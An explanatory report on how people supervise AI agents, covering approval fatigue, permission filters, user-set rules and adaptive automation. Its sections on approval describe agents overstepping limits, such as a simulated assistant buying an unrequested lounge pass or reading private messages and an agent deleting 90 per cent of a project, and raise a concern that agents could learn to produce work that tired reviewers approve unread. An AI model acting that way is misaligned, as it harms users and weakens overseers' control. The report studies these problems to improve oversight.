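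Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, ran a randomised trial with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, and Warwick Business School's *AI-Team* reports that generative AI improved their performance. An office professional can read an AI's suggestion when she is ready, but a player with one minute to fill a recipe has to react to her partner at once.

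### When only approval is left

In both the letter-counting and the inspection experiments, people still did the whole task themselves. Many AI agents take over most of the task and leave the person to approve the result. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, tested what this does to people's interest, using 285 students who each wrote a 1,000-word story alone and another the next day with ChatGPT 3.5. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three ways of sharing the second story:

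- ChatGPT produced the idea, outline, draft and edits, and the student could only accept or reject them
- the student came up with the idea and outline alone, then ChatGPT drafted and edited
- the student and ChatGPT worked together from start to finish.

Students who could only approve took about as long as the others and were less satisfied. They rated the flexibility of the process 4.31 out of 7, compared with 5.10 when they wrote alone. In essays about the experience, they expressed less pride in their stories and less sense of partnership with the AI. One felt "super removed from the content of the story". The change in readers' ratings of their stories was also 0.43 points less favourable, on a seven-point scale, than for students who worked with ChatGPT throughout. Students who had written the best stories alone were less effective when they could only approve than in either of the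 other arrangements.

The evidence on flexibility is weaker, because the differences between the groups in how their ratings changed could have been due to chance. The model was old, and an agent that writes better stories might leave people prouder of them, although Hosanagar and Ahn expect the loss of satisfaction to outlast improvements in AI. Their approval condition was also unusually strict because they told students not to contribute any ideas, whereas a developer who reviews an agent's code can ask for changes. Still, the result is consistent with the low involvement that Schutz and colleagues' EEG recordings suggested in students using coding agents. It also suggests that approving work doesn't necessarily take less time than helping to produce it.

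The effect may carry over to whatever a person does next. Fortune (2025) describes four experiments by Yukun Liu, Suqing Wu and colleagues with about 3,500 people, who did tasks such as writing a performance review for a subordinate. Some used ChatGPT for the first task only, while others did both tasks without help. When the ChatGPT group moved on to the second task, their intrinsic motivation (interest in the work itself) fell by 11 per cent and their boredom rose by 20 per cent. These percentages are less exact than they look, because rating scales have no true zero. The researchers think people felt less in charge of what they produced with AI. The second task may also have seemed dull because it was slow by comparison.

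This is awkward for a designer who wants people to keep doing some work by hand so that they can take over when the agent fails. A developer who has spent the morning with agents may find her hour of manual practice more tedious than it used to be. She could try practicing before she starts the agents.

AI can also make people more motivated. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* (2026) describes a study in which Iranian students who learned English with help from ChatGPT ended up writing more accurately and feeling more motivated than students taught without it. Students who use AI to learn still have to do the writing, and quick feedback can show them that they are improving, whereas someone who approves finished work gets little sense of improving. *The convergence paradox* (2026) cites experiments in which people felt less ownership of text they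 had produced with AI, and regained it only as they contributed more to the work themselves.

### When less effort looks like relief

Effort is one of the six scales in NASA-TLX, so a person who stops trying can lower her score without the work becoming easier. Suppose an inspector gives effort a weight of 3 and lowers her rating from 65 to 45 because she trusts the robot to find the defects. Her weighted score falls by 3 × 20 / 15 = 4 points, nearly as much as the 4.7-point drop in the hypothetical comparison between coding by hand and coding with an agent. If her manager looks only at the total, he may conclude that the robot has made her work easier.

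Asking an inspector about her effort may not reveal that she is missing more defects. In Cymek and colleagues' experiment, students who worked with a robot missed more defects than those who worked alone, but rated their effort just as high. An organisation therefore needs to include some defects that the robot has missed and count how many the inspector finds. A lower load rating is an improvement only if she still finds these defects.

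The effect of discouragement and boredom on load is less clear. A person who gives up against a fast robot has less to do, but may feel more frustrated. Someone bored by approving an agent's work may find it tiring to stay alert, as people do when they keep watch. In an interview published by Dropbox, Dell'Acqua warned of people "falling asleep at the wheel" with AI, meaning they copy its answers without checking and stop using their own skills. Such a person might truthfully report a very light load.

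### What a designer can change

Tying pay to joint output has the most direct evidence of any remedy for discouragement. It is unlikely to reduce social loafing and could increase it, because it matters less who did what when the reward is shared. A team that adopts it should therefore also track what each person contributes.

A simpler precaution is not to rank people against agents. If a manager displays how many jobs each developer and each agent has finished, the developers will usually lose, and they will learn little that helps them work better. Kshirsagar and colleagues' results support removing such a display, but their experiment did not test this, because every participant could see the robot's score.

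For work that depends on a person's ideas, the designer can let that person decide what to make before the agent starts. When Hosanagar and Ahn tested this, it avoided the clearest losses in quality and satisfaction without taking longer overall. In software, the developer might choose the structure of a new feature and write its most important tests, then let an agent fill in the rest. This also gives her something to check the code against. For tedious, routine paperwork, Hosanagar and Ahn acknowledge that it may be enough for a person to approve the agent's work.

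Separate responsibilities make it clear what each side has contributed. In Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment, dividing the stages of writing between student and ChatGPT produced much the same results as working together throughout, including the quality of the stories and the students' pride in them. Cymek and colleagues did not test separate responsibilities for inspection, where dividing the work could easily do more harm than loafing. If the robot had looked only for soldering faults and the students only for everything else, each defect would have been checked once instead of twice. With each catching about 80 per cent, they would have found roughly 19 of the 24 defects in the last quarter, compared with the 22 they found by checking the same boards. Dividing the work makes more sense when the robot and the person are good at different things, or when a second check adds little.

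Where the work has to overlap, feedback can show the inspector that her check matters. The factory could remove the robot's marks from a few known defects each day and tell her afterwards how many she found. This would give her a reason to search boards that the robot had passed, and give her manager a measure of how well she searches. Research on human teams supports making individual contributions visible, but these experiments did not test such feedback with a machine partner. The factory should first try it on some shifts and compare how many of the robot's real misses reach customers from those shifts and from the others.

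## Deciding when an agent should ask for attention or approval

A developer who is willing to check an agent's work carefully can still miss a serious mistake if she gets too many requests, or gets them while concentrating on something else. An agent that asks before every step leaves her little time for her own work, but one that never asks may do damage before she finds out. The designer has to decide which actions the agent should ask about and when it should ask.

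### What an interruption costs

When an agent interrupts a developer with a request, answering it takes only part of the time she loses. She first has to stop her own work, perhaps after finishing a line or noting where she was. She then has to turn her attention to the agent and understand the request. After she answers, she has to find her place again and rebuild whatever she was holding in working memory.

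Suppose a person needs 5 seconds to stop her work, 20 to understand and answer an agent's request, and 60 to resume. Twelve separate requests an hour take her 12 × 85 seconds, or 17 minutes, of which only 4 are spent understanding and answering them. If the agents deliver the same requests in three groups of four, she stops and resumes only three times, and the total falls to just over 7 minutes. But the agents have to wait an average of 7.5 minutes if a request arises every 5 minutes and she answers a group every 20.

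Grouping also delays her chance to correct an agent that has misunderstood the job. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 people preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during the task rather than all at the end.

Understanding and answering a request is the easiest part to measure. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people approved or refused every action of a simulated assistant and spent about 8 seconds on each. They had no other work to stop or resume, so a busy person would lose more time.

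A request is worth making if the harm it is likely to prevent is greater than its cost. Let *q* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the time it would take to repair the damage, *d* the chance that the developer would catch the problem if asked, and *c* the time the request costs her. The agent should ask if

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

With the 85 seconds from the example, a 50 per cent chance that she catches the problem and 5 hours of repairs, the agent should ask whenever the chance of harm is above about 0.9 per cent. If she could undo the damage in 10 minutes, it should ask only when the chance of harm is above 28 per cent. Making actions easy to reverse can therefore make many requests unnecessary. The formula leaves out the time the agent spends waiting and the harmless actions she might refuse. It also treats each request separately, although every request may leave her a little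 less likely to catch the next problem.

### Why people stop looking closely

Most requests for approval concern harmless actions, so they are effectively false alarms. Hospital staff have the same problem with patient monitors. When most alarms need no action, people tend to respond more slowly to the few that do, which is known as *alarm fatigue*. Suppose one alarm in 100 is real and each takes a minute to check. A nurse then spends 99 minutes on false alarms for every real one. If she always finishes what she is doing before she responds, the delay is usually harmless, but she will be late when a patient needs her.

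*Approval fatigue* is the decline in scrutiny when someone has to approve many actions, most of them harmless. Two other tendencies can look similar to an observer. *Automation bias* is accepting a machine's suggestion, even a wrong one, instead of using one's own judgement. *Complacency* is watching a machine less closely because it has worked well so far.

A developer with approval fatigue approves the two-hundredth command of the day without reading it. A developer with automation bias accepts an agent's explanation of a fault even though the log in front of her contradicts it. A complacent developer no longer opens the log because the agent has been right all week. A break might cure the fatigue without affecting the other two. Mitchell and colleagues add that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, so the order in which an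 interface presents information also matters.

Approval rates are weak evidence of any of these tendencies. Salerno and colleagues cite a 93 per cent approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A rate that high need not mean users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of requests if 99 per cent were harmless. Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users let the agent act without approval more often but also interrupt it more often, so at least some of them seem to have changed how they supervise rather than stopped supervising.

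What people report about their own habits is more revealing. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests. They could choose more than one answer:

- 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully
- 33.6 per cent skimmed them
- 20.6 per cent approved them by default
- 33.6 per cent had become less careful over time.

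The last figure is probably too low, since people may not notice the change or want to admit it. One interviewee found careful reading "exhausting", and another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. But about three-quarters of people took more care with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 per cent did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to ration attention, provided that people can tell which requests are dangerous.

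### When faulty work looks finished

Accepting an agent's finished work is also a form of approval, and the work may show no sign of danger. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the automatic checks caught in two, and had a defect that the checks missed in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

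Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how confident they were. The sixteen participants who caught one hidden defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they caught the defect. An organisation could use such ratings to compare one reviewer's checking across tasks, but not to rank reviewers against each other, because people who generally rated themselves higher did not check more.

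A visible failure seems to restore attention, but only briefly. Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern holds, a general warning given hours before a risky request will do little, and designers should put the warning next to the request.

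After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out, participants dealt with 51 per cent of hidden defects in the second half of the session, up from 28 per cent before. Their confidence hardly changed. The improvement suggests that learning about one's own misses may help, but practice could also explain it.

### Filtering requests before they reach a person

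If people's careful attention is limited, a filter can save it for the requests that need it most. The filter might be a set of fixed rules or another AI system that reads each request and approves the harmless ones without asking a person. The filter will make mistakes, so the designer has to compare what it misses with what a tired person would miss.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents make 300 requests a day, 3 of them harmful. A filter sends a reviewer 90 per cent of the harmful requests and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, and lets the rest go ahead. Each review takes 20 seconds. A fresh reviewer catches 90 per cent of the harmful requests she sees, but one tired from reviewing 300 requests catches only half.

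| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to review | 300 | about 18 |
| Review time | 100 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Harmful requests that reach her | 3 | 2.7 |
| Harmful share of what she sees | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 6.5 |
| Chance that she catches each one | 50% | 90% |
| Harmful requests caught, on average | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The filter misses an average of 0.3 harmful requests a day, so the reviewer never sees them. But she is less tired because she has fewer requests to review, and she catches more additional harmful requests than the filter misses. She also has more reason to look closely, because each request that reaches her is far more likely to be harmful.

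The filter helps as long as the share of harmful requests it passes on, multiplied by the share of those that she catches, is larger than the share she would catch without it. Here that is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, compared with 0.5. The result can reverse in several ways:

- *The reviewer was not that tired.* If she would catch 85 per cent without the filter, she stops 2.55 harmful requests a day without it and 2.43 with it.
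- *The filter is worse than expected.* It has to pass on at least 56 per cent of the harmful requests to be worth using.
- *She trusts the filter too much.* If she assumes that it has already done the checking and catches fewer than 56 per cent of the harmful requests it passes on, she would do better without it.
- *The filter misses the worst cases.* The total damage rises if the requests it misses do more than about seven times as much harm as the ones it passes on, even though she catches more of them overall.

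Yan tested a program that could form part of such a filter. It used a language model to sort tools by what they can do, such as deleting files or spending money. In a simulation with rules that blocked one kind of action at a time, it let through 14 per cent of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4 per cent of those it should have let through. These error rates are close to those in the invented example, and the test set deliberately included ambiguous tools. But the program classified tools rather than single actions, and the same tool can delete a temporary file or a year's accounts. When the program sent uncertain cases to a person, 11 per cent of the tools it should have stopped could still pass without review, because it had assigned high confidence to most of its mistakes.

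### Approving each action or setting rules in advance

Another way to reduce requests is to let people set rules in advance. In August 2026, Yan compared this with two alternatives in a study of 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were needed for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

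One group decided on every action. For a second group, a language model let eight actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the person to decide. People in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. All other actions went ahead automatically.

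| | Every action | Automatic routing | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 96 of 238 | 142 of 308 | 133 of 199 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who set their own rules were the least protected from overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of it than people who decided on every action. Assignment was not fully random, because Yan later recruited more people for the rules group alone, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, among those assigned at random. The difference between the rules group and automatic routing was less certain and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

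The rules had little effect because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. They therefore still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. "Allow" rules let through only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Both actions covered by the private information rules went beyond the assigned tasks, so "never" would have blocked them without interfering with those tasks, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

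The experiment can't show why people in this group approved more of the requests they saw. Their rules had already removed some actions, so they saw a different selection of requests, but this can't fully explain the difference because more overreaching actions also went ahead in total. Perhaps choosing "ask" made people feel they had already been careful. They felt about as much in control as the other groups did, so a designer relying on their impressions would not have noticed the weaker protection.

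Approving an overreaching action was not always a mistake. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many travellers would welcome such a call. The evidence is better that people abandoned limits they had set themselves. Before the simulated day, participants said how the assistant should handle various actions. People in the rules group later approved 24 of 56 overreaching actions that they had said it should never take.

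Automatic routing gives a first test of whether fewer requests lead to better decisions. It cut the number of requests from 18 to 10 without hiding any overreach, yet people blocked no more overreach than when they decided on everything. But 18 requests in an 11-minute session are unlikely to tire anyone, so this doesn't refute the filter example. A proper test would need hundreds of requests over a working day.

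Rules that people set themselves might also compare better over a longer period. Setting them took about half a minute and then saved about 45 seconds of decisions. If people kept the same rules for a five-day week, they would save a little over three minutes, but the weaker protection would also continue.

### Making requests easier to judge

Even a reviewer with enough time and energy needs a request she can understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The reports covered 158 cases of actual harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses not shown to cause harm. User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80, someone had let the agent act without approval, and in 31, the approval prompt told the user too little. Some reports showed both problems.

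A typical prompt shows a command for the user to approve or reject. The command may be a long line of code that few people could follow, or a short one that runs a script whose contents the prompt doesn't show. In such cases, the user doesn't have enough information to tell which files the command will change, and neither reading it more carefully nor taking a break will help.

Strict settings can also lead people to remove protection. One user switched off a safeguard against deletion so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. Public reports can't show how common such losses are, since people rarely write about it when nothing goes wrong. But among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover what was lost, 40 per cent involved at least some permanent loss.

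Zhong and colleagues propose asking for approval after the agent has made its changes, when the effects are visible. Their file system, YoloFS, holds the changes separately until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect what each command did and undo it, and the user reviews the remaining changes at the end. During the job, the system asks the user only about sensitive access, such as reading a private key, because nobody can undo a leak.

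Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, so the user would have had to reject them herself. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer interactions with the user and matched the usual success rate. These results support delaying approval for changes that the user can reverse. They don't show that she would notice one bad change in a long list at the end of a session. Programmers missed hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, which suggests that she might not.

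### Protecting the reviewer's attention

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agent developers should take the needs of the people who oversee agents as seriously as the agents' capabilities. Their position paper groups its proposals by how they work but does not test any of them.

| Kind of measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The reviewer records her own view before seeing the agent's; she answers a question such as what evidence would change her mind |
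| Choice of decisions | The agent has set limits within which it needs no approval; related actions come as one batch; software checks whatever needs no judgement |
| Monitoring of reviews | The organisation tracks review times and disagreements, plants known errors and re-examines past decisions |
| Training | Reviewers do some of the work without AI, and learn which errors to expect and how to notice their own fatigue |
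| Scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long or risky jobs |
| Roles | Reviewers know the subject, gain nothing from approving, and have no output targets that reward haste |

Most of these measures come from earlier research on automation and computer use, so some have support from other settings. Two of the monitoring ideas are new. One is to track whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise, and the other is to track whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires. The second reflects a concern that if developers train agents by counting every approval as a sign of good work, hasty approvals could teach them to produce work that people approve without much thought.

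Friction adds to the reviewer's load, while better selection of the decisions she sees reduces it, so the order in which a designer introduces them matters. Suppose a question that makes the reviewer think adds 30 seconds to each request. That would add two and a half hours to her day if she saw all 300 requests from the filter example, and probably worsen her fatigue, but only 9 minutes if she saw just the 18 that get past the filter. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people may like a system less when it discourages them from relying on it too much, which is another reason to limit friction to the few requests that need it.

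Recent experiments suggest problems with some of the other measures. Limits on what an agent may do alone save attention only if they decide something in advance, and most of the rules in Yan's experiment did not. Automatic checks can free a reviewer from routine work, but most of the hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study got through after the checks had passed.

Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated answers and propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one particular person. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may come from fatigue. As a reasonable compromise, the software could propose such a rule when the user isn't busy, show her the earlier requests it would have covered, and let her confirm it. Yan also suggests giving the user a short countdown to cancel reversible actions. This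 would save her from answering harmless requests, but it would protect her only if she is watching.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt some people's prediction that the problem will fade as users get used to agents, as they did to search engines. They argue that people judge a search result after it appears, but have to authorise an agent's actions as it works. The little evidence available gives their doubts some support. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, skilled programmers dealt with more of the hidden defects than beginners did, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than those with less.

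Mitchell and colleagues think better explanations are necessary, but are less confident than others that they will solve the problem. They point out that reading an explanation takes some of the same attention as reviewing a request, and that an explanation can be wrong. An explanation also can't help someone who has been approving requests for six hours. She needs the organisation to change her schedule, or an agent that adjusts how it asks to suit her condition.

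Planting known errors can show whether a reviewer is still paying attention, as with the circuit board inspector. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating a miss as a signal for a break, a change of task or more training. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers could use the results to judge reviewers' performance, and that reviewers may try to improve their scores instead of their reviews. A single miss is weak evidence. Even after ten weeks with one planted error each working day, or 50 in total, an estimate that a reviewer catches half of them would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

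## Adjusting the agent's share to the person's load

A reviewer in her sixth hour of approving requests needs more help than one who has just sat down, but most agents do the same share of the work for both. In *adaptable automation*, the person changes the agent's share as she works, for example by telling it to handle routine alerts until she finishes a report, while in *adaptive automation* the system changes its own share according to her state or the situation. Aviation researchers have studied adaptive automation since at least 1992, when *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues) was published.

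One cockpit computer reduced a crew's work during the cruise but added to it before landing. An adaptive version could take over more before landing and leave the crew enough to do during the cruise to stay alert.

### The loop

An adaptive system repeats five steps:

1. It estimates the person's load, for example from the last 30 seconds of data.
2. It compares the estimate with a threshold, which ideally comes from her own earlier data.
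3. If the estimate is too high, it takes on more work. It can simplify part of a task, perhaps by sorting a list for her, or take over a whole task.
4. It checks whether her load fell and her work improved.
5. It waits before it changes anything again.

A system that skips the fourth step can keep giving ineffective help, and one that skips the fifth may switch a task back and forth. If the only threshold is 70 and the load estimate drifts between 68 and 72, the task could move between the person and the agent every half minute. Designers can prevent this by using two thresholds and a minimum time. For example, the system might take over above 75 and hand the task back only below 55 and after at least three minutes. It would then respond more slowly, which may leave the person overloaded or idle for a while.

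### What should trigger a switch?

The estimate can come from a single event, the person's performance, signals from her body, or a model that combines several facts about the situation.

| Trigger | Example | Delay | Main source of error | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Air traffic control assigns a new runway | None | The same event is easy for one person and hard for another | None |
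| Performance | She misses changes on a display | Help comes after the work has suffered | Extra effort can hide overload, and mistakes have other causes | Low, unless she has to do an extra task |
| Bodily signals | Her pupils widen | Seconds to minutes | Light, movement and emotion change the signals too | She needs sensors and calibration |
| Model of the situation | Traffic is dense and the weather is bad | None, and it can look ahead | It leaves out her skill, tiredness and worries | None |

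Bodily signals differ a good deal in speed. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, had people steer a marker, watch gauges, manage fuel and answer radio calls, all on one screen. Their pupils were larger in the five seconds after a radio call than in the five seconds before it. Rowan measured heartbeat variability over five-minute stretches, which are too long to detect a short peak in load. Blood oxygen at the front of the brain did not distinguish easy from hard conditions, possibly because it changes too slowly for such a fast task.

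Even pupil size, the quick signal, was not dependable. In Rowan's last study, people rated their load at 51 per cent of their maximum when they steered by hand and 37 per cent when the computer steered, but their average pupil size was about the same in both conditions. A system that relied on average pupil size would have missed this difference.

False alarms are also a problem, because overload is usually rare. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites laboratory work that estimated load from several bodily signals with better than 90 per cent accuracy. Suppose a person is overloaded in 6 of the 120 half-minutes in an hour. A detector that catches 90 per cent of overloaded half-minutes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others would flag about 5 of those 6 and about 11 of the other 114, so about two-thirds of its alarms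 would be false.

A person's performance can be used to trigger help from an agent. In one 2009 experiment, people supervised several uncrewed vehicles and got automated help when they noticed too few changes on the display. They noticed more changes and reported less load than people who got the same kind of help all the time. The trigger suited the help in this case because missed changes were the problem.

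### Leaving the decision to the person

With adaptable automation, the person can use knowledge that no sensor can provide, such as that the next hour will be worse than this one. She also knows that a switch has happened, because she made it. But she first has to notice that she has too much to do, choose what to hand over, and tell the agent, all when she has the least attention to spare. In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, Clamann (2003) lists who invokes the automation as one of the important design decisions for such a system.

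Brown, Folger and colleagues (2021), in *Task Handoff Between Humans and Automation*, observed 20 military officers fighting forest fires in a computer game. A researcher played an automated agent, which gained new abilities in each of three rounds. Once the officers could put several tasks into one message, they handed over more tasks in about the same number of messages, but their load ratings did not fall. The game also became harder as the agent improved, which could have hidden a drop in load. Still, the result suggests that the number of tasks handed over may be a poor measure of how much an agent helps.

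As a compromise, the system can suggest a switch and the person can confirm it. That protects her from surprises but sends her another request when she is busy. She could avoid the extra request by setting a rule beforehand, for example that the agent takes the routine alerts whenever more than ten are waiting.

### Does the timing matter?

In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (Kaber and Endsley, 2004), people did a control task on a computer while watching a gauge. The computer helped at a low, intermediate or high level for 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the time, and they worked by hand for the rest. The experiment also included fully manual and fully automated control for comparison. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a dissertation that appears to describe the same experiment, reports 30 participants.

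The level of help had the most effect on the main task. People performed best with a low level of help. Intermediate levels improved their situation awareness but did not improve performance or reduce load. The share of time with automation had the most effect on load. The longer the computer helped, the lower people rated the load of the main task and the better they watched the gauge.

Kaber and Endsley switched the automation according to a schedule, regardless of the person's load, so their experiment can't show whether a well-timed switch is better than a badly timed one. It does show that a test of timing has to control for how much of the time the automation helps. An adaptive system that helps half the time will probably reduce load compared with no help, even if it chooses when to help at random.

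In an experiment published in 2007, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell had people control simulated drones while a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, used their bodily signals to distinguish high from low load. People performed better with help during periods of high load than with no help or help at random times. The help also worked better when the researchers set the difficulty level that triggered it separately for each person instead of using the group's average.

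Another experiment used an even stricter control. The computer took over a tracking task or gave it back according to one person's EEG, and a second person received the same sequence of switches regardless of her own state. People performed better and rated their load lower when the switches followed their own EEG. Together, these results are good evidence that timing can matter, at least in the laboratory and with equipment that few workplaces would accept.

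### Two people and two robots at Tufts

Researchers at Tufts University later tried a less cumbersome version with a team. In *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates*, by Aygun, Fu and colleagues, two people in virtual-reality headsets worked with two robots to look after a simulated space station. Whenever a power tube failed, a person had to switch it off, a robot had to fix it, and a person had to switch it on again. The people also had to mark rock formations on a map from spoken reports, a task the robots could not do. Each ten-minute trial had 24 tube repairs and 45 map reports, which came faster as the trial went on.

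The robots ordinarily patrolled the station's three wings and announced when a wing had a broken tube, but did not identify the tube. In the adaptive trial, the system estimated each person's load every 30 seconds. If either estimate was too high, the robots changed their behaviour for the next 30 seconds. A robot that found a broken tube named it, waited beside it and reminded the people to switch it off. While it waited, it could not look for other broken tubes.

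The headset measured pupil size. Beforehand, each person watched a screen brighten from black to white in 18 steps, so that the software could measure how her pupils reacted to light and subtract that effect. She then did a five-minute trial alone, with rising difficulty. The software smoothed and squared the corrected signal, and set her threshold at its average plus two standard deviations.

Every pair did one adaptive and one ordinary trial, in an order that varied between pairs.

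| Average per trial | Ordinary robots | Adaptive robots |
|---|---|---|
| Tubes repaired | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Tubes permanently broken | 12.2 | 9.2 |
| Final health of the station | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| Correct marks on the map | 16.6 | 20.2 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the map result was not. Aygun and colleagues conclude that robots that adapt to people's load can improve a team's performance. The gain was large for this team and task, but the experiment doesn't show that the adaptation caused it. The robots spent 80 per cent of the adaptive trial in their more helpful mode, and nobody tested robots that stayed in that mode throughout or entered it at random. Knowing which tube is broken is useful even to people who aren't busy. Aygun and colleagues believe permanent help would have done worse because the robots would have missed new failures, which is plausible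 but untested.

The detector may also have been poor at finding peaks. It triggered whenever either person's highest reading in a half-minute crossed the threshold, so brief spikes could set it off often. Yet the researchers had to exclude three pairs in which neither person ever crossed the threshold. Technical faults had already removed eight of the original 24 pairs, which left 13. Aygun and colleagues did not report whether anyone's load fell, so although the repairs show that the team did more, people may have worked just as hard.

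The paper describes how a bad adaptation could prolong high load. If a robot stopped moving whenever it detected high load, the people would have to look for broken tubes themselves, which would keep their load high and the robot still.

### Load that outlasts the switch

Rowan's dissertation included 120 people in three studies, but only the last 40 experienced switches during a continuous task. Their steering changed between manual and automatic every five minutes for 20 minutes. Their pupils were larger in the 30 seconds after a switch than in the 30 seconds before it, but Rowan could not detect a difference when he compared full minutes. He concludes that a switch can add to load for up to half a minute, even when the automation lowers it later.

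Fifteen of the 40 people did not immediately notice that automatic steering was on, despite training and six on-screen and audio cues. Someone who hasn't noticed may keep steering, or trying to, when she could be doing something else.

Performance did not change detectably around the switches. An earlier experiment with 24 people who were not pilots also found no loss of performance after short spells of automation ended. Participants may have made up for any loss with extra effort. Rowan's evidence on load is also limited, because pupils widen when something catches a person's attention, and the difficulty of the other tasks changed at some of the same moments as the steering. Every switch happened at a set time, so the study measured the burden of switching and not the benefit of good timing.

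Load can also depend on what a person was doing just before. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of drone swarms. One drone vanished in each clip, and people reported its colour and rated their load from 1 to 7. They tended to rate their load higher when the number of drones had just fallen by two than when it had stayed the same, and lower when it had just risen by two. This pattern disappeared when the number changed by eight or more, but people were then less accurate after increases and more accurate after decreases.

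Hunt and colleagues call the first effect workload residue, meaning that some of the earlier load remains. A simpler possible explanation is that people stay close to the last number they gave. The differences were small, and the researchers report no statistical test. If the residue is real, an adaptive system that removes a little work may detect no improvement at its next check and remove more unnecessarily.

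In some studies, adaptive help increased people's mental load. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), people operated a robot remotely with both hands. In the first task, their average rating of mental load was 4.3 without assistance, 5.9 in one group with assistance, and 6.2 in a group whose assistance adapted to their state. By the second task, the gap between the highest and lowest groups had shrunk from 1.9 points to 0.6, which is consistent with people needing time to learn how the assistance behaved. In a driving study, automation that adapted the driving itself to task demands raised drivers' load and lowered their performance.

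### One badly timed switch

The invented case of the security analyst who handles alerts about possible attacks can show how these problems combine. The system checks her average load over the last 30 seconds. It gives all open alerts to an agent if the average is above 70 and gives them back to her if it is below 50.

| Time | What happens | Her load | Estimate at the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:15 | Five alerts arrive together, and she starts to compare them. | 85 | |
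| 0:30 | The estimate still includes the quiet period before. | 85 | 63 |
| 0:55 | She realises that one faulty update caused all five. She only has to close them. | 50 | |
| 1:00 | The agent takes over the alerts. | 50 | 79 |
| 1:05 | She can't close the first alert. She finds that the agent has disconnected two laptops, and tries to work out why. | 90 | |
| 1:30 | Her checking keeps the estimate high, so the agent stays in charge. | 90 | 83 |
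| 1:35 | She gives up and waits. | 30 | |
| 2:00 | The agent hands back three half-finished alerts, and she has to read its notes. | 85 | 40 |
| 2:30 | The agent takes over again. | 85 | 85 |

If the agent had left her alone, she could have closed all five alerts by about 1:20. The first switch responded to a peak that had already passed. It took away work she had nearly finished and gave her something new to investigate, and the resulting load caused the system to keep switching.

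A minimum time between switches would delay the second takeover but not prevent the first. A better remedy is to leave her the alerts she has opened and give the agent only new ones. A mistaken switch then disrupts her little, because nothing she is working on changes. The Tufts robots had a similar advantage, since they changed their own behavior and left the people's tasks alone.

### A submarine that estimates its operator's load

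Body-worn sensors are hard to use on a submarine, where people change shifts and work in cramped spaces, so Conklin and colleagues propose estimating load from data the vessel already records. Their example is a technician who helps track other vessels and, in the proposal, also watches a security display for nearly a thousand devices. An AI system investigates the alerts and writes out its reasoning faster than anyone can read it.

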